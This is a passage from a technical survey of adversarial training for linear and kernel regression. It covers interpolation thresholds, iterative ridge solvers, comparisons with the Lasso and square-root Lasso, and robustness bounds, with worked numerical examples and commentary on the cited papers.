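For the random Fourier features, Ribeiro and colleagues drew the frequencies with a scale of 0.01, so each cosine changes slowly with the inputs. If the ten diabetes variables are standardised and 0.01 is the standard deviation of the frequencies, two typical patients have a kernel value of about 0.999. Their feature vectors are then almost parallel, which usually makes the threshold low and an exact fit hard to compute accurately.

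### Adding features at a fixed radius

In the reverse experiment of 2022, Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the radius and added features to 100 samples until the model suddenly began to interpolate. They used four radii and ten repetitions.

The features in this experiment had variance 4, which doubles the thresholds estimated earlier for variance 1. The estimates give the number of features at which ℓ2 training should start to interpolate:

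| Radius | Labels without noise | Labels of pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 158 | about 210 |
| 0.1 | about 102 | about 116 |
| 0.05 | about 101 | about 108 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 102 |

At the smallest radius, the predicted drop is almost indistinguishable from the ordinary interpolation boundary at p = n. The largest radius is the most informative because there are dozens of feature counts at which exact fits exist but adversarial training does not yet select one.

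Under ℓ∞ attacks, the threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so the drops should be much further apart. For noise labels, the drop for radius 0.1 is roughly estimated to occur at about 300 features. The drop for radius 0.5 should require more than 13,000 features, even using the looser upper bound on the threshold.

Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 hidden variables and saw the same behaviour. They left out one curve for radius 0.5 because the solver became ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors could change its answer substantially.

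### Wheat genomes

The wheat data cover 504 lines and 1.1 million nucleotides, and the task is to predict a continuous plant trait. Ribeiro and colleagues trained on 252 lines and tested on the other 252. Neighbouring nucleotides are correlated, so they started from a pruned genome and drew five random subsets each of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features.

With 16,000 genetic features, the training error of ridge regression and the Lasso fell slowly as the penalty decreased, while the error of adversarial training dropped abruptly, after which the model fitted all 252 training labels to numerical precision. These features are correlated and take only a few values, so the transition does not depend on having Gaussian data.

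On the test lines, the benefit of stopping short of an exact fit shrank as the number of features grew. With 1,000 features, ℓ∞ training at its best radius and the tuned Lasso both clearly beat the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, but the three became nearly equal as features were added. The same happened with ℓ2 training, ridge regression and the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator. The minimum-ℓ2 interpolator was better than the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator with 1,000 features but worse at the larger sizes.

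This comparison favors tuned adversarial training, because every radius up to δ̄ returns the interpolator and a search that includes such a radius can always select it. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the best radius by grid search and do not describe a separate validation set. If they chose it by test error, the tuned model could not do worse than the interpolator, and the gap at 1,000 features somewhat overstates the benefit of tuning. The near-tie at 16,000 features is more convincing, because tuning gained little even with this advantage.

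### Solving the problem with repeated ridge regressions

The 2022 and 2023 experiments used CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex optimisation. It converts adversarial training into a quadratic program whose size grows with the number of features plus the number of samples. The dedicated solver that Ribeiro and colleagues published later replaces this program with a series of weighted ridge regressions. It relies on an identity for positive numbers a and b:

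$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\Bigl(\frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}\Bigr),\qquad\text{with the minimum at }\eta=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For sample i, let a be the absolute residual |rᵢ| and b the attack term δ‖β‖\*. With η held fixed, the right-hand side for an ℓ2 attack is a weighted squared residual plus a weighted squared norm, which is a ridge regression. The solver alternates between solving this regression for β and updating the weights. The weight on the squared residual of sample i is

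$$w_i=\frac{|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*}{|r_i|} .$$

The published formula omits δ here, but the derivation requires it. Without δ, the iteration would solve a different problem unless δ = 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the solver also gives each coefficient its own penalty weight, which grows as that coefficient approaches zero.

The method needs fewer operations than the general solver because it solves smaller linear systems. When features outnumber samples, each ridge regression reduces to a system with one equation per sample. For 252 samples and 16,000 features, the formulas of Ribeiro and colleagues give about 1 billion operations per iteration, compared with about 270 billion for the general solver.

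On the full pruned wheat genome, which has 55,067 features, the dedicated solver converged in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. At 10,000 features the dedicated solver took 13 seconds and CVXPY took 141, and at 30,000 features they took 42 and 165 seconds. CVXPY's failure at 55,067 features is much worse than the smaller runs would suggest.

The five-minute figure may not apply to interpolating fits. Ribeiro and colleagues report the wheat model's accuracy at their default radius, which is probably above δ̄.

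### Why the threshold is numerically delicate

As a residual approaches zero, its weight wᵢ grows without limit. If the attack term is 0.7, a residual of 0.1 has weight 8, and a residual of 0.001 has weight 701. This growth lets a sequence of ridge regressions approach an exact fit.

A short calculation gives the speed. Near the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator, each iteration multiplies the residual of sample i by

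$$n\,\delta\,|\hat\alpha_i| .$$

The sample with the largest entry in the dual vector converges most slowly, with a convergence factor of exactly δ/δ̄. Its residual shrinks below the threshold and stops shrinking at the threshold, where the factor is 1. Above the threshold, the residual grows, so the iteration moves away from the exact fit.

With a single sample of length 1 and label 1, every step can be calculated exactly. If the radius is 0.5 and the initial prediction is 0.5, the residuals are 0.5, 0.333, 0.2, 0.111 and 0.059, and the ratio of the residual to the prediction halves at each step.

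To avoid dividing by zero, Ribeiro and colleagues replace each absolute value |a| with √(a² + ε), where ε = 10⁻²⁰. This rounds off the corner in the loss at a scale of 10⁻¹⁰, so the smoothed problem has no exactly interpolating solution. The residual for the slowest sample is about √ε·s/√(1 − s²), where s = δ/δ̄. The table shows how both difficulties increase near the threshold.

| δ/δ̄ | Iterations to shrink the slowest residual by 10¹⁰ | Residual left by the smoothing |
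|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 220 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 2,300 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 23,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The smoothing has little effect on the measured threshold, but slow convergence can make it too low. At 99% of the actual threshold, the true training error is zero, but a solver stopped after 100 iterations still leaves a visible error.

The opposite mistake is possible just above δ̄, where the true training error is positive but small enough to be taken for zero. In the example with two perpendicular inputs and labels 1 and 2, the error grows like 6.4(δ − δ̄)². Treating every error below 0.001 as zero would place the threshold about 2% too high, and a cut-off of 0.00001 would place it about 0.2% too high.

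Computing δ̄ from the dual problem is safer than reading it off a training curve. Adversarial training is also unnecessary below δ̄, because solving a linear system gives the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator and solving a linear program gives a minimum-ℓ1 one.

### Whether gradient methods reach the exact fit

Practitioners train neural networks with gradient descent, so it matters whether gradient methods also find the interpolator. For ordinary least squares they do, because the gradient shrinks with the residuals, so the steps get smaller automatically. At the corner of the adversarial loss, the gradient instead jumps from one nonzero value to another.

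For the same single sample at radius 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is −0.5 just below the label and 1.5 just above it. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent raises the prediction by 0.005 whenever it is slightly too low and lowers it by 0.015 whenever it is slightly too high, so the prediction keeps crossing the label and generally never settles on it. The training error is sometimes as high as about 0.0002, although the optimum is an exact fit. Gradually reducing the step size fixes this because the loss is convex, but convergence is slow.

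In one regression example, Ribeiro and colleagues found that plain gradient descent was still about 10⁻⁶ above the lowest possible loss after 10,000 iterations. Their own method, which solves each ridge regression approximately, came within 10⁻¹⁰ of that minimum in 100 iterations. The two methods used a similar number of gradient evaluations.

Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one sample or a small batch at a time, has the same difficulty. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict its path when the number of features is large and the inputs are Gaussian. For ℓ2-adversarial least squares with a single class of inputs, it proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, although such rates exist for ordinary least squares without label noise. The loss formula suggests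 that this is because an ordinary update is proportional to the residual r, while an adversarial update is proportional to |r| + δ‖β‖₂, which stays positive when r reaches zero.

When the process does converge, Sabelli shows that the limit solves a ridge regression problem whose penalty depends on the dynamics. This is distinct from the interpolation result because Sabelli's algorithm draws a new sample at every step, never reuses old ones, and targets the expected adversarial loss over the whole population. There is no fixed training set to interpolate, even when the algorithm has used fewer samples than there are features.

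The population problem does have a related threshold. Sabelli notes that for least squares, the true coefficients minimise the expected adversarial loss at every radius below some positive value. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and labels without noise, a direct calculation gives a threshold of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The loss again has a corner at the true coefficients, because the mean absolute residual grows in proportion to the distance from them. Label noise rounds off this corner, so the true coefficients are not optimal at any positive radius unless they are all zero.

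The threshold δ̄ behaves differently, because a model with more features than samples can fit noisy labels exactly and the corner remains. Sabelli's analysis therefore leaves open how stochastic gradient descent behaves over repeated passes through a fixed training set at a radius below δ̄. The one-sample calculation suggests that, with a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent would stay near the interpolator without reaching it.

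## Comparison with ridge regression, the Lasso and the square-root Lasso

Ridge regression and the Lasso reach an exact fit only as their penalty vanishes, but adversarial training is not the only method that gets there sooner. The square-root Lasso, which statisticians use when they do not know the noise level, also fits the training data exactly at a positive penalty. It minimises

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2}\;+\;\tau\|\beta\|_1 ,$$

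where τ is the penalty strength. The squared objective is easier to compare with the others. Each method minimises the mean squared residual plus one of these terms:

| Method | Term added to the mean squared residual |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | λ‖β‖₂² |
| Lasso | λ‖β‖₁ |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 2δ‖β‖₂ × (mean absolute residual) + δ²‖β‖₂² |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 2δ‖β‖₁ × (mean absolute residual) + δ²‖β‖₁² |
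| Square-root Lasso, squared | 2τ‖β‖₁ × (root mean square residual) + τ²‖β‖₁² |

The last two rows differ only in how they average the residuals. The root mean square is never below the mean absolute value, and the two are equal only when all residuals have the same size.

### The limits of ridge regression and the Lasso

The ridge residuals are $n\lambda(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where K is again the matrix of inner products between inputs. For small λ they are close to $n\lambda K^{-1}y$, so each sample's residual is proportional to its weight in the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator.

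For the Lasso, the limit needs more care, because with more features than samples the solution may not be unique. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a result of Tibshirani that the solution found by one particular algorithm, LARS, converges to a minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. The Lasso's predictions are unique in any case, and they change piecewise linearly with λ. On the last piece before λ = 0 the residuals are exactly

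$$r=\frac{n\lambda}{2}\,\hat\alpha ,$$

where α̂ is the dual vector for ℓ∞ attacks, or the shortest one if there are several. The dual vector that determines the threshold of adversarial training therefore also determines how fast the Lasso approaches an exact fit.

### The threshold of the square-root Lasso

At an exact fit, the unsquared error norm has a corner. Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2023), in *Square Root LASSO*, give the subgradients that the argument needs: at zero, the subgradients of the Euclidean norm are all vectors of length at most 1. The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator β̂ is then optimal exactly when some vector u of length at most 1 satisfies

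$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}X^\top u=\tau g ,$$

where g is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β̂. As in the proof for adversarial training, u/(τ√n) must solve the dual problem. The square-root Lasso therefore returns the interpolator if and only if

$$0<\tau\le\bar\tau=\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_2} .$$

The threshold for adversarial training is δ̄ = 1/(n max|α̂ᵢ|), which depends on the largest entry of the dual vector α̂ in absolute value rather than on its Euclidean norm. The ratio τ̄/δ̄ lies between 1 and √n. If the entries of α̂ behave like Gaussian draws, the ratio is about 2.6 for 60 samples.

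Statisticians have mainly tried to rule out exact fitting by such methods. Stucky and van de Geer (2015), in *Sharp Oracle inequalities for square root regularization*, study the unsquared error with a general norm as penalty and make an "overfitting" assumption that keeps the residuals away from zero. The assumption includes a lower limit on the penalty. When the labels are pure noise, this limit equals the penalty at which all coefficients become zero, so the assumption is sufficient to rule out exact fitting but can be far from the exact threshold.

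*The Squared-Error of Generalized LASSO* (Oymak, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2013) derives an error formula for Gaussian inputs of the form D/(n − D), where D depends on the penalty and rises to the number of features p as the penalty goes to zero. When p > n, D reaches n before the penalty reaches zero, so the formula must break down there. The paper divides the penalty range into three "regions of operation", and the lowest is probably the one where the fit is exact.

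Stucky and van de Geer also describe a link that explains why one method has a threshold and the other does not. Every square-root Lasso fit with nonzero residuals is a Lasso fit with penalty

$$\lambda=2\tau\times(\text{root mean square residual}) .$$

As the residuals shrink, the equivalent Lasso penalty shrinks with them, so τ need not go to zero for λ to do so.

On the last piece of the Lasso path, the residuals are proportional to λ, so the formula gives τ = τ̄ for every λ on that piece. All these Lasso fits therefore minimize the square-root Lasso objective at τ̄. As soon as τ exceeds τ̄, the solution jumps to the end of the piece with the largest λ. The training error of the square-root Lasso therefore always jumps at its threshold, whereas that of adversarial training usually rises continuously from zero.

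For two samples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) and labels 1 and 2, the only exact fit is (1, 1), and α̂ is (1, 0.5).

| Method | Exact fit up to | All coefficients zero from |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | only in the limit λ → 0 | λ = 4 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | δ = 0.50 | δ = 1.33 |
| Square-root Lasso | τ = 0.63 | τ = 1.26 |

At 2% above their respective thresholds, adversarial training has a training error of about 0.0008, while the square-root Lasso has already dropped the first feature and has an error of about 0.63. With many samples and features, the last piece of the Lasso path can be short, in which case the jump is small.

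Here, the square-root Lasso goes from an exact fit to the zero model within a factor of two in τ, while the Lasso passes through the same models as its penalty increases from 0 to 4. This may partly explain a trade-off that Berk and colleagues report. In their simulations, the best τ hardly depended on the noise, but the fitted coefficients were more sensitive to the penalty than with the Lasso. Their stability theorems assume that the model does not fit the labels exactly, so they do not cover τ below τ̄, where the interpolator is optimal.

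### Limits on rows and limits on columns

Both methods are cases of robust regression, which minimises the error under the worst perturbation Δ of the whole data matrix:

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal S}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2 .$$

In their 2022 preprint, Ribeiro and colleagues compare the methods by the set 𝒮 of perturbation matrices Δ that the adversary may use. If 𝒮 limits each row of Δ, the adversary has a separate budget for every sample, and the problem is adversarial training. If 𝒮 limits the Euclidean length of each column, the adversary has a budget for each feature, which it can divide among the samples. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had already proved that this second problem is the square-root Lasso.

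In the notation used here, the limit on each column is √n τ. The 2023 paper uses the same symbol for the column limit and the penalty, and so omits the factor √n. With 100 samples and τ = 0.1, the adversary can shift a feature by 0.1 in every sample, or by 1 in a single sample. An ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.1 can make only the first of these changes.

At equal parameters, the column adversary is thus at least as strong as the row adversary. Against an exact fit, however, both cause the same loss, because there is no existing error for the column adversary to concentrate on. Against the zero model neither causes any. Switching to the column adversary can only make the models in between look worse, which gives the order visible in the table:

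$$\bar\delta\le\bar\tau\le\tau_0\le\delta_0 ,$$

where τ₀ is the smallest penalty at which the square-root Lasso returns the zero model.

### Between the exact fit and the zero model

Above δ̄, adversarial training can follow almost the same path as the Lasso or ridge regression, but only on certain data. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an equivalence for nonnegative labels and features that each average zero over the samples. It holds as long as the coefficients are small enough:

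$$\|\hat\beta\|_*\le\min_i\frac{|y_i|}{\|x_i\|} .$$

Under this condition no prediction exceeds its label, so every residual is nonnegative and the mean absolute residual equals the mean residual. Since the features average zero, so do the predictions, and the mean residual is the mean label ȳ. The term that multiplies the norm by the mean absolute residual therefore becomes 2δȳ‖β‖\*, a penalty proportional to the norm.

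For ℓ∞ attacks the solution is therefore a Lasso solution. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no closed formula converts δ into λ in advance. Once the solution is known, comparing the optimality conditions gives

$$\lambda=2\delta\bigl(\bar y+\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\bigr) .$$

For ℓ2 attacks, the same comparison gives the ridge penalty λ = δ² + δȳ/‖β̂‖₂, which grows without limit as the coefficients approach zero. Adversarial training can therefore reach the zero model at a finite radius, while ridge regression only approaches it as λ goes to infinity.

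Using the diabetes data, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted each coefficient against the ℓ1 norm of the whole model, and the curves for the Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable. Both methods set some coefficients exactly to zero. The curves remained similar even where the condition on the coefficients failed. To explain this, they argue that in large samples, if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, multiplying each sample by the sign of its residual leaves the average input close to zero.

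None of this describes the path just above an interpolation threshold. If every feature averages zero over the samples, the rows of X sum to zero, so X cannot have full row rank. Every model's predictions then also average zero over the samples, so no model can match positive labels exactly. The large-sample argument also fails when p is much larger than n, because no combination of the samples with weights 1 and −1 comes close to zero.

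In the earlier example with two perpendicular inputs, ridge regression shrinks both predictions by the same factor at every penalty, while ℓ2 adversarial training still fits the first label exactly at perturbation sizes well above δ̄. The adversarial loss has a corner wherever any one residual is zero, whereas the square-root Lasso's loss has a corner only where all residuals are zero.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

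The right penalty λ for the Lasso depends on how noisy the labels are. *Statistical Theory for High-Dimensional Models* (2014) requires λ to exceed a bound on the largest inner product between the noise and a feature, divided by n. This bound grows in proportion to the standard deviation σ of the noise. *Optimistic lower bounds for convex regularized least-squares* (2017) proves that the prediction error becomes substantially larger once λ falls somewhat below the recommended level.

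The square-root Lasso avoids the problem because its penalty τ can be set without knowing the noise level σ. One guarantee, quoted in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019), requires τ ≥ 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/(√n‖ε‖₂), where ε is the vector of label noise. The noise level cancels in this ratio, as it does in the zero-solution radius. *Improved bounds for Square-Root Lasso and Square-Root Slope* (2017) obtains optimal error rates with penalties that are also independent of σ.

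Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Suppose true coefficients β\* generated the labels, so that y = Xβ\* + ε. If

$$\delta>\delta^*=3\,\frac{\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty}{\|\varepsilon\|_1} ,$$

then the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the noise-free labels satisfies

$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2\le 8\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\Bigl(\frac1n\|\varepsilon\|_1+10\,\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\Bigr) .$$

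For Gaussian noise and features with entries of at most M in absolute value, a radius proportional to M√(log p / n) meets the condition with high probability for any noise level σ. The bound then shrinks like σ√(log p / n), the rate the Lasso achieves when σ is known. But the second term in the bracket does not shrink with the noise, so the two guarantees match only when δ‖β\*‖₁ is small compared with σ.

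The radius δ\* lies above the interpolation threshold δ̄ when there is enough data, which Ribeiro and colleagues prove by contradiction. If δ\* were below δ̄, the error bound would apply to the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. An interpolator reproduces the noise, so its average squared gap from the noiseless responses is about σ². But the bound goes to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below this value. The proof also requires, though they do not state it, that log p / n goes to zero and ‖β\*‖₁ does not grow too fast.

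It also needs a great deal of data. With 16,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and ‖β\*‖₁ = σ = 1, the contradiction appears only at about 39,000 samples, because the constants in the bound are large. A more direct calculation does better. The interpolator's norm is at least ‖ε‖₂²/‖Xᵀε‖∞ − ‖β\*‖₁, by the dual problem. Putting this into the earlier bound on δ̄ in terms of the noise gives

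$$\bar\delta\le\frac{\|\varepsilon\|_1/n}{\|\varepsilon\|_2^2/\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty-2\|\beta^*\|_1} ,$$

whenever the denominator is positive. In the same example, this places δ̄ below δ\* from a little over 100 samples.

The distinction matters because practitioners use smaller radii than the theorem requires. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) dropped the factor 3 from their default radius because they found that the method worked better without it. The direct bound implies that, without this factor, the ratio in the example exceeds δ̄ from about 500 samples onward. On the wheat data, the default radius gave an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

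In an earlier wheat experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues set the radius to half the ratio, computed from simulated noise. For Gaussian data of the same size (252 samples and 16,000 features), half the ratio is about 0.16. This is above 0.05, the rough estimate of δ̄ for noise labels, so training with even this radius should not interpolate such labels.

With little or no noise, adversarial training with the default radius can interpolate. Suppose the label equals the first feature in Gaussian data of the same size. The threshold is then the mean absolute value of that feature, about 0.80. The default radius is about 0.37, which is below the threshold, so adversarial training fits every label exactly. It also recovers the true coefficients, so interpolation is desirable here. The claim that the recommended radius avoids interpolation therefore depends on the labels being noisy.

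Xie and Huo (2024) sharpened the error bound for sparse problems. According to Ribeiro and colleagues' summary of the result, a similar radius gives an error of order σ²s log p / n when only s true coefficients are nonzero and the features satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which prevents nearly sparse combinations of features from cancelling. (The summary has σ, but the units require σ².) This bound falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n and matches the Lasso's rate under the same conditions.

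*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* extends the idea to kernels. For a normalised kernel, a radius proportional to 1/√n gives an error bound of order σR/√n, where R is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression attains the same order if the user sets its penalty from the ratio σ/R. If that ratio is unknown, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. For σ = 0.1 and R = 1, σR is 0.1 and σ² + R² is 1.01, so the bounds differ about tenfold, though the actual errors may not.

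The direct bound on the threshold applies to kernels as well. For Gaussian noise, and a kernel narrow enough that no single direction dominates the kernel matrix, it gives approximately

$$\bar\delta\lesssim\frac{0.8}{\sqrt n-2R/\sigma} .$$

A radius of 1/√n is therefore above the threshold once √n exceeds about 10R/σ. This requires about 100 samples when σ = R, and about 10,000 when the noise is ten times weaker (σ = R/10).

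## What the threshold means for robustness

Adversarial training returns the same model at every radius from just above zero up to δ̄, so raising the radius within that range adds no robustness. With 60 samples and 200 independent Gaussian features, the ℓ2 threshold is near 0.5, or about 3% of the length of a typical input. Training against shifts of 2% of that length therefore gives the same coefficients as training against shifts of 1%.

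Below δ̄, ℓ2 adversarial training adds nothing to ordinary training, because gradient descent started from zero also finds the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator. ℓ∞ adversarial training gives a different model, the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, but it gives the same one at every nonzero radius below δ̄.

Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the same theorem more favourably. The minimum-norm interpolator is fitted without adversarial training, but it is the best linear model on the training set against attacks of size δ̄. Since δ̄ usually grows with the number of features, they expect larger models to also be more robust on new data.

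An interpolator that is optimal on the training set under attack need not be optimal on new data. Suppose the labels are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and features far outnumber the n samples. Under an attack of size δ̄, the ℓ2 interpolator has a root mean squared training error of about s/√(2 ln n), or 0.35s for 60 samples, compared with s for the model that always predicts zero. The interpolator is optimal here only because it has memorised the labels. On new data, the zero model's error is still s, which no model can beat, and the interpolator does worse at every attack radius because its predictions are unrelated to the labels and only add to the error.

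### A bound on the robustness gap

The robustness gap is the root of the expected squared error under attack minus the root of the expected squared error without attack, both on new data. Write E(δ) for the first of these roots at attack radius δ, so that E(0) is the second, and A(δ) for the root of the adversarial training error. For the minimum-norm interpolator, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that

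$$E(\delta_{\text{test}})-E(0)\;\le\;\frac{\delta_{\text{test}}}{\bar\delta}\,A(\bar\delta) .$$

The bound seems to favour a large threshold, but the threshold cancels. For an interpolator, A(δ̄) = δ̄‖β̂‖\*, and the right-hand side is just

$$\delta_{\text{test}}\|\hat\beta\|_* .$$

This simpler bound holds for any linear model, whether or not it interpolates. The attack raises the absolute error on every new sample by δ_test‖β‖\*, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. The bound is fairly tight. If the errors on new data are Gaussian, the gap is always between 0.80 and 1 times δ_test‖β‖\*.

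The gap therefore depends on the norm, which can be only loosely related to the threshold. For example, when the nearly parallel inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) both have label 1, the ℓ2 threshold is 0.045 and the norm is 1. Changing the second label to 1.05 raises the threshold sixteenfold, to 0.71, but lowers the norm only to 0.71.

A second inequality brings the threshold back. The product δ̄‖β̂‖\* is at most the mean absolute label, as the test of shrinking all coefficients together showed. Combining this with the simpler bound gives

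$$E(\delta_{\text{test}})-E(0)\;\le\;\frac{\delta_{\text{test}}}{\bar\delta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i| .$$

This version of the bound does shrink as the threshold grows. If δ̄ is ten times the size of the attack, the gap is at most a tenth of the mean absolute label. But a low threshold doesn't imply a large gap. With the labels 1 and 1 above, the new bound is 22δ_test, while the norm gives δ_test.

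### Small gap, large error

A small gap only means that the attack makes little difference. The model may be poor even without it. The table compares two datasets, each with 60 samples, 2,000 features and label noise of variance 1. In the first, the features are independent and the true coefficients have length 1. In the second, every feature is one hidden variable plus its own noise of variance 1, and the label is the hidden variable plus noise. The attack's size is 1% of the length of a typical input, and the figures are estimates for the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator.

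| | Independent features | One hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold δ̄ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness gap | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Squared error without attack | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Squared error under attack | 2.3 | 1.24 |
| Squared error of the zero model | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The thresholds and gaps agree, but only the second interpolator is worth using.

A very large model can be more robust than a smaller one and still do worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero. Ribeiro and Schön studied independent features with true coefficients of squared length 2, noise of variance 1 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. They found that adding features beyond p = n lowers the error under attack, even where it raises the ordinary error, because the coefficients shrink. For Gaussian data, their formulas give a squared error under attack of about 14 with a tenth as many features as samples, 19 with twice as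 many, 7.2 with ten times as many and 4.1 with a hundred times as many. The zero model has an error of 3 under any attack, and the interpolator's error approaches that value from above as features are added.

The best support for the favourable reading comes from Ribeiro and Schön's simulations with hidden variables. With 20 hidden variables and 200 samples, the error under ℓ2 attack kept falling beyond p = n and ended lower than in any model with fewer features than samples. The ordinary error fell too.

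Ribeiro and colleagues also report that their interpolators became more robust as they added features. For ℓ2 attacks, they set the test radius to 1% of the typical input length. For ℓ∞ attacks, they give it as 1% of the inputs' ℓ1 norm, which would move each of 200 Gaussian features by 1.6 standard deviations. This radius would also grow in proportion to the number of features p, faster than ‖β̂‖₁ falls, so the attacks would do more damage as features were added, contrary to the reported result. The stated radius may therefore be a misprint, and the ℓ2 results are easier to interpret.

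The threshold is a better guide to the effect of adding samples. In an example with 20,000 independent features, the true coefficient vector has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the attack is 1% of the input length. Going from 60 to 600 samples leaves the ordinary squared error at about 2.0 but raises δ_test‖β̂‖₂ from 0.11 to 0.35. The threshold falls at the same time, from about 4.5% of the input length to 1.1%. Ribeiro and Schön also noted that the norm of the interpolator grows with the number of training samples if the inputs keep a constant length.

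### Attacks in a different norm

All of this assumes that the test attack matches the norm that the interpolator minimizes. An ℓ∞ attack on the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator can change the prediction by up to δ_test‖β̂‖₁, and ‖β̂‖₁ can be as large as √p‖β̂‖₂. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound for this case therefore has an extra factor of √p.

In practice the loss comes close to that worst case. Ribeiro and Schön measured both norms in simulations and estimated that ‖β̂‖₁ is about 0.8√p times ‖β̂‖₂. They left the constant as a conjecture, but one would expect it if the coefficients resemble Gaussian draws, because the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian is about 0.8. For 60 samples with noise labels of variance 1, going from 2,000 to 20,000 features cuts ‖β̂‖₂ from 0.18 to 0.055, while ‖β̂‖₁ stays near 6.2. The extra features therefore protect the model against ℓ2 attacks but not against ℓ∞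 attacks of a fixed radius. By the earlier rough estimate for noise labels, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator would have an ℓ1 norm of only 2.9 with 2,000 features and 2.3 with 20,000.

The mismatch is largest when the features shrink as their number grows. In an example that Ribeiro and Schön adapted from work on image classifiers, each of p features equals y/√p plus noise of variance 1/p. A model with all coefficients equal to 1/√p has an ℓ1 norm of √p and predicts y with a squared error of 1/p. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, this error rises from 0.01 to about 1.2 with 100 features, and from 0.0001 to about 100 with 10,000.

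Part of this comes from the units. A feature has a standard deviation of 0.14 in the first case and 0.014 in the second, so the same radius is 0.7 standard deviations in the first and 7 in the second. Ribeiro and Schön point out that several influential examples of fragility in high dimensions combine an ℓ∞ attack with inputs of constant Euclidean length, often implicitly. In the data with 20 hidden variables, when they instead kept the largest coordinate roughly constant, the error under ℓ∞ attack stayed about level as p grew.

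Training in the right norm helps. With inputs of constant length and a radius of 0.01 in both training and testing, Ribeiro and Schön found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso avoided the steady growth in ‖β̂‖₁ seen with ridge regression and small-radius ℓ2 training. But this is partly because the ℓ∞-trained model ends up ignoring its inputs. The zero-solution radius for ℓ∞ attacks shrinks as the individual features get smaller, so a fixed training radius eventually exceeds it and every coefficient becomes zero.

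### Exact fits to noiseless labels

Label noise is an obvious reason to avoid an exact fit. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (NeurIPS 2021), Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues studied data without it. Their labels were an exact linear function of independent Gaussian features, with a true coefficient vector of length 1. They compared the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator with ridge regression at its best penalty, under ℓ2 attacks of radius ε = 0.4. The test adversary could use only shifts perpendicular to the true coefficient vector, because these leave the correct label unchanged.

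For large samples, they prove that the squared error under attack tends to

$$R+\varepsilon^2P+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}PR} ,$$

where R is the ordinary squared error and P is the squared length of the part of the estimated coefficients that is perpendicular to the true ones. Simulations with 1,000 samples matched the formula closely. Evaluating it at three ratios gives:

| Features per sample | Interpolator | Best ridge fit | Zero model |
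|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1 |

In this noiseless setting, the best ridge penalty is zero without an attack but positive with one, because a small penalty λ raises R only in proportion to λ² but lowers P in proportion to λ. The penalty helps only modestly, though, and at six features per sample the best ridge fit is hardly better than the zero model.

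For 1,000 samples and noiseless labels, the earlier estimate gives a threshold δ̄ of about 0.27, 0.47 and 0.60 for the three ratios. In the last two rows, the attack radius of 0.4 is below the threshold, so training at that radius would return the interpolator, which does worse under attack than a model that ignores its inputs. In these cases, only training at a radius above δ̄, and therefore above the test radius, can do better.

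Donhauser and colleagues left ℓ2 adversarial training out of this comparison because, they said, it prevents interpolation in regression. This is true in the limit they study, because with a fixed number of features per sample δ̄ shrinks like 1/√(ln n) and eventually falls below any fixed radius. But the decay is so slow that, at four features per sample, δ̄ drops below 0.4 only above 10,000 samples, so the claim isn't true at the size of their own simulations.

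Ridge regression with a positive penalty corresponds to stopping gradient descent early. *Robust Linear Regression* proves that early-stopped gradient descent is as robust as possible against Euclidean attacks, up to a constant factor. Under such attacks, gradient descent may therefore pass a more robust model on its way to the interpolator. When the adversary can move inputs further in some directions than in others, early stopping can be arbitrarily far from optimal, and the paper proposes giving each feature its own learning rate.

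### Adversarially trained random features

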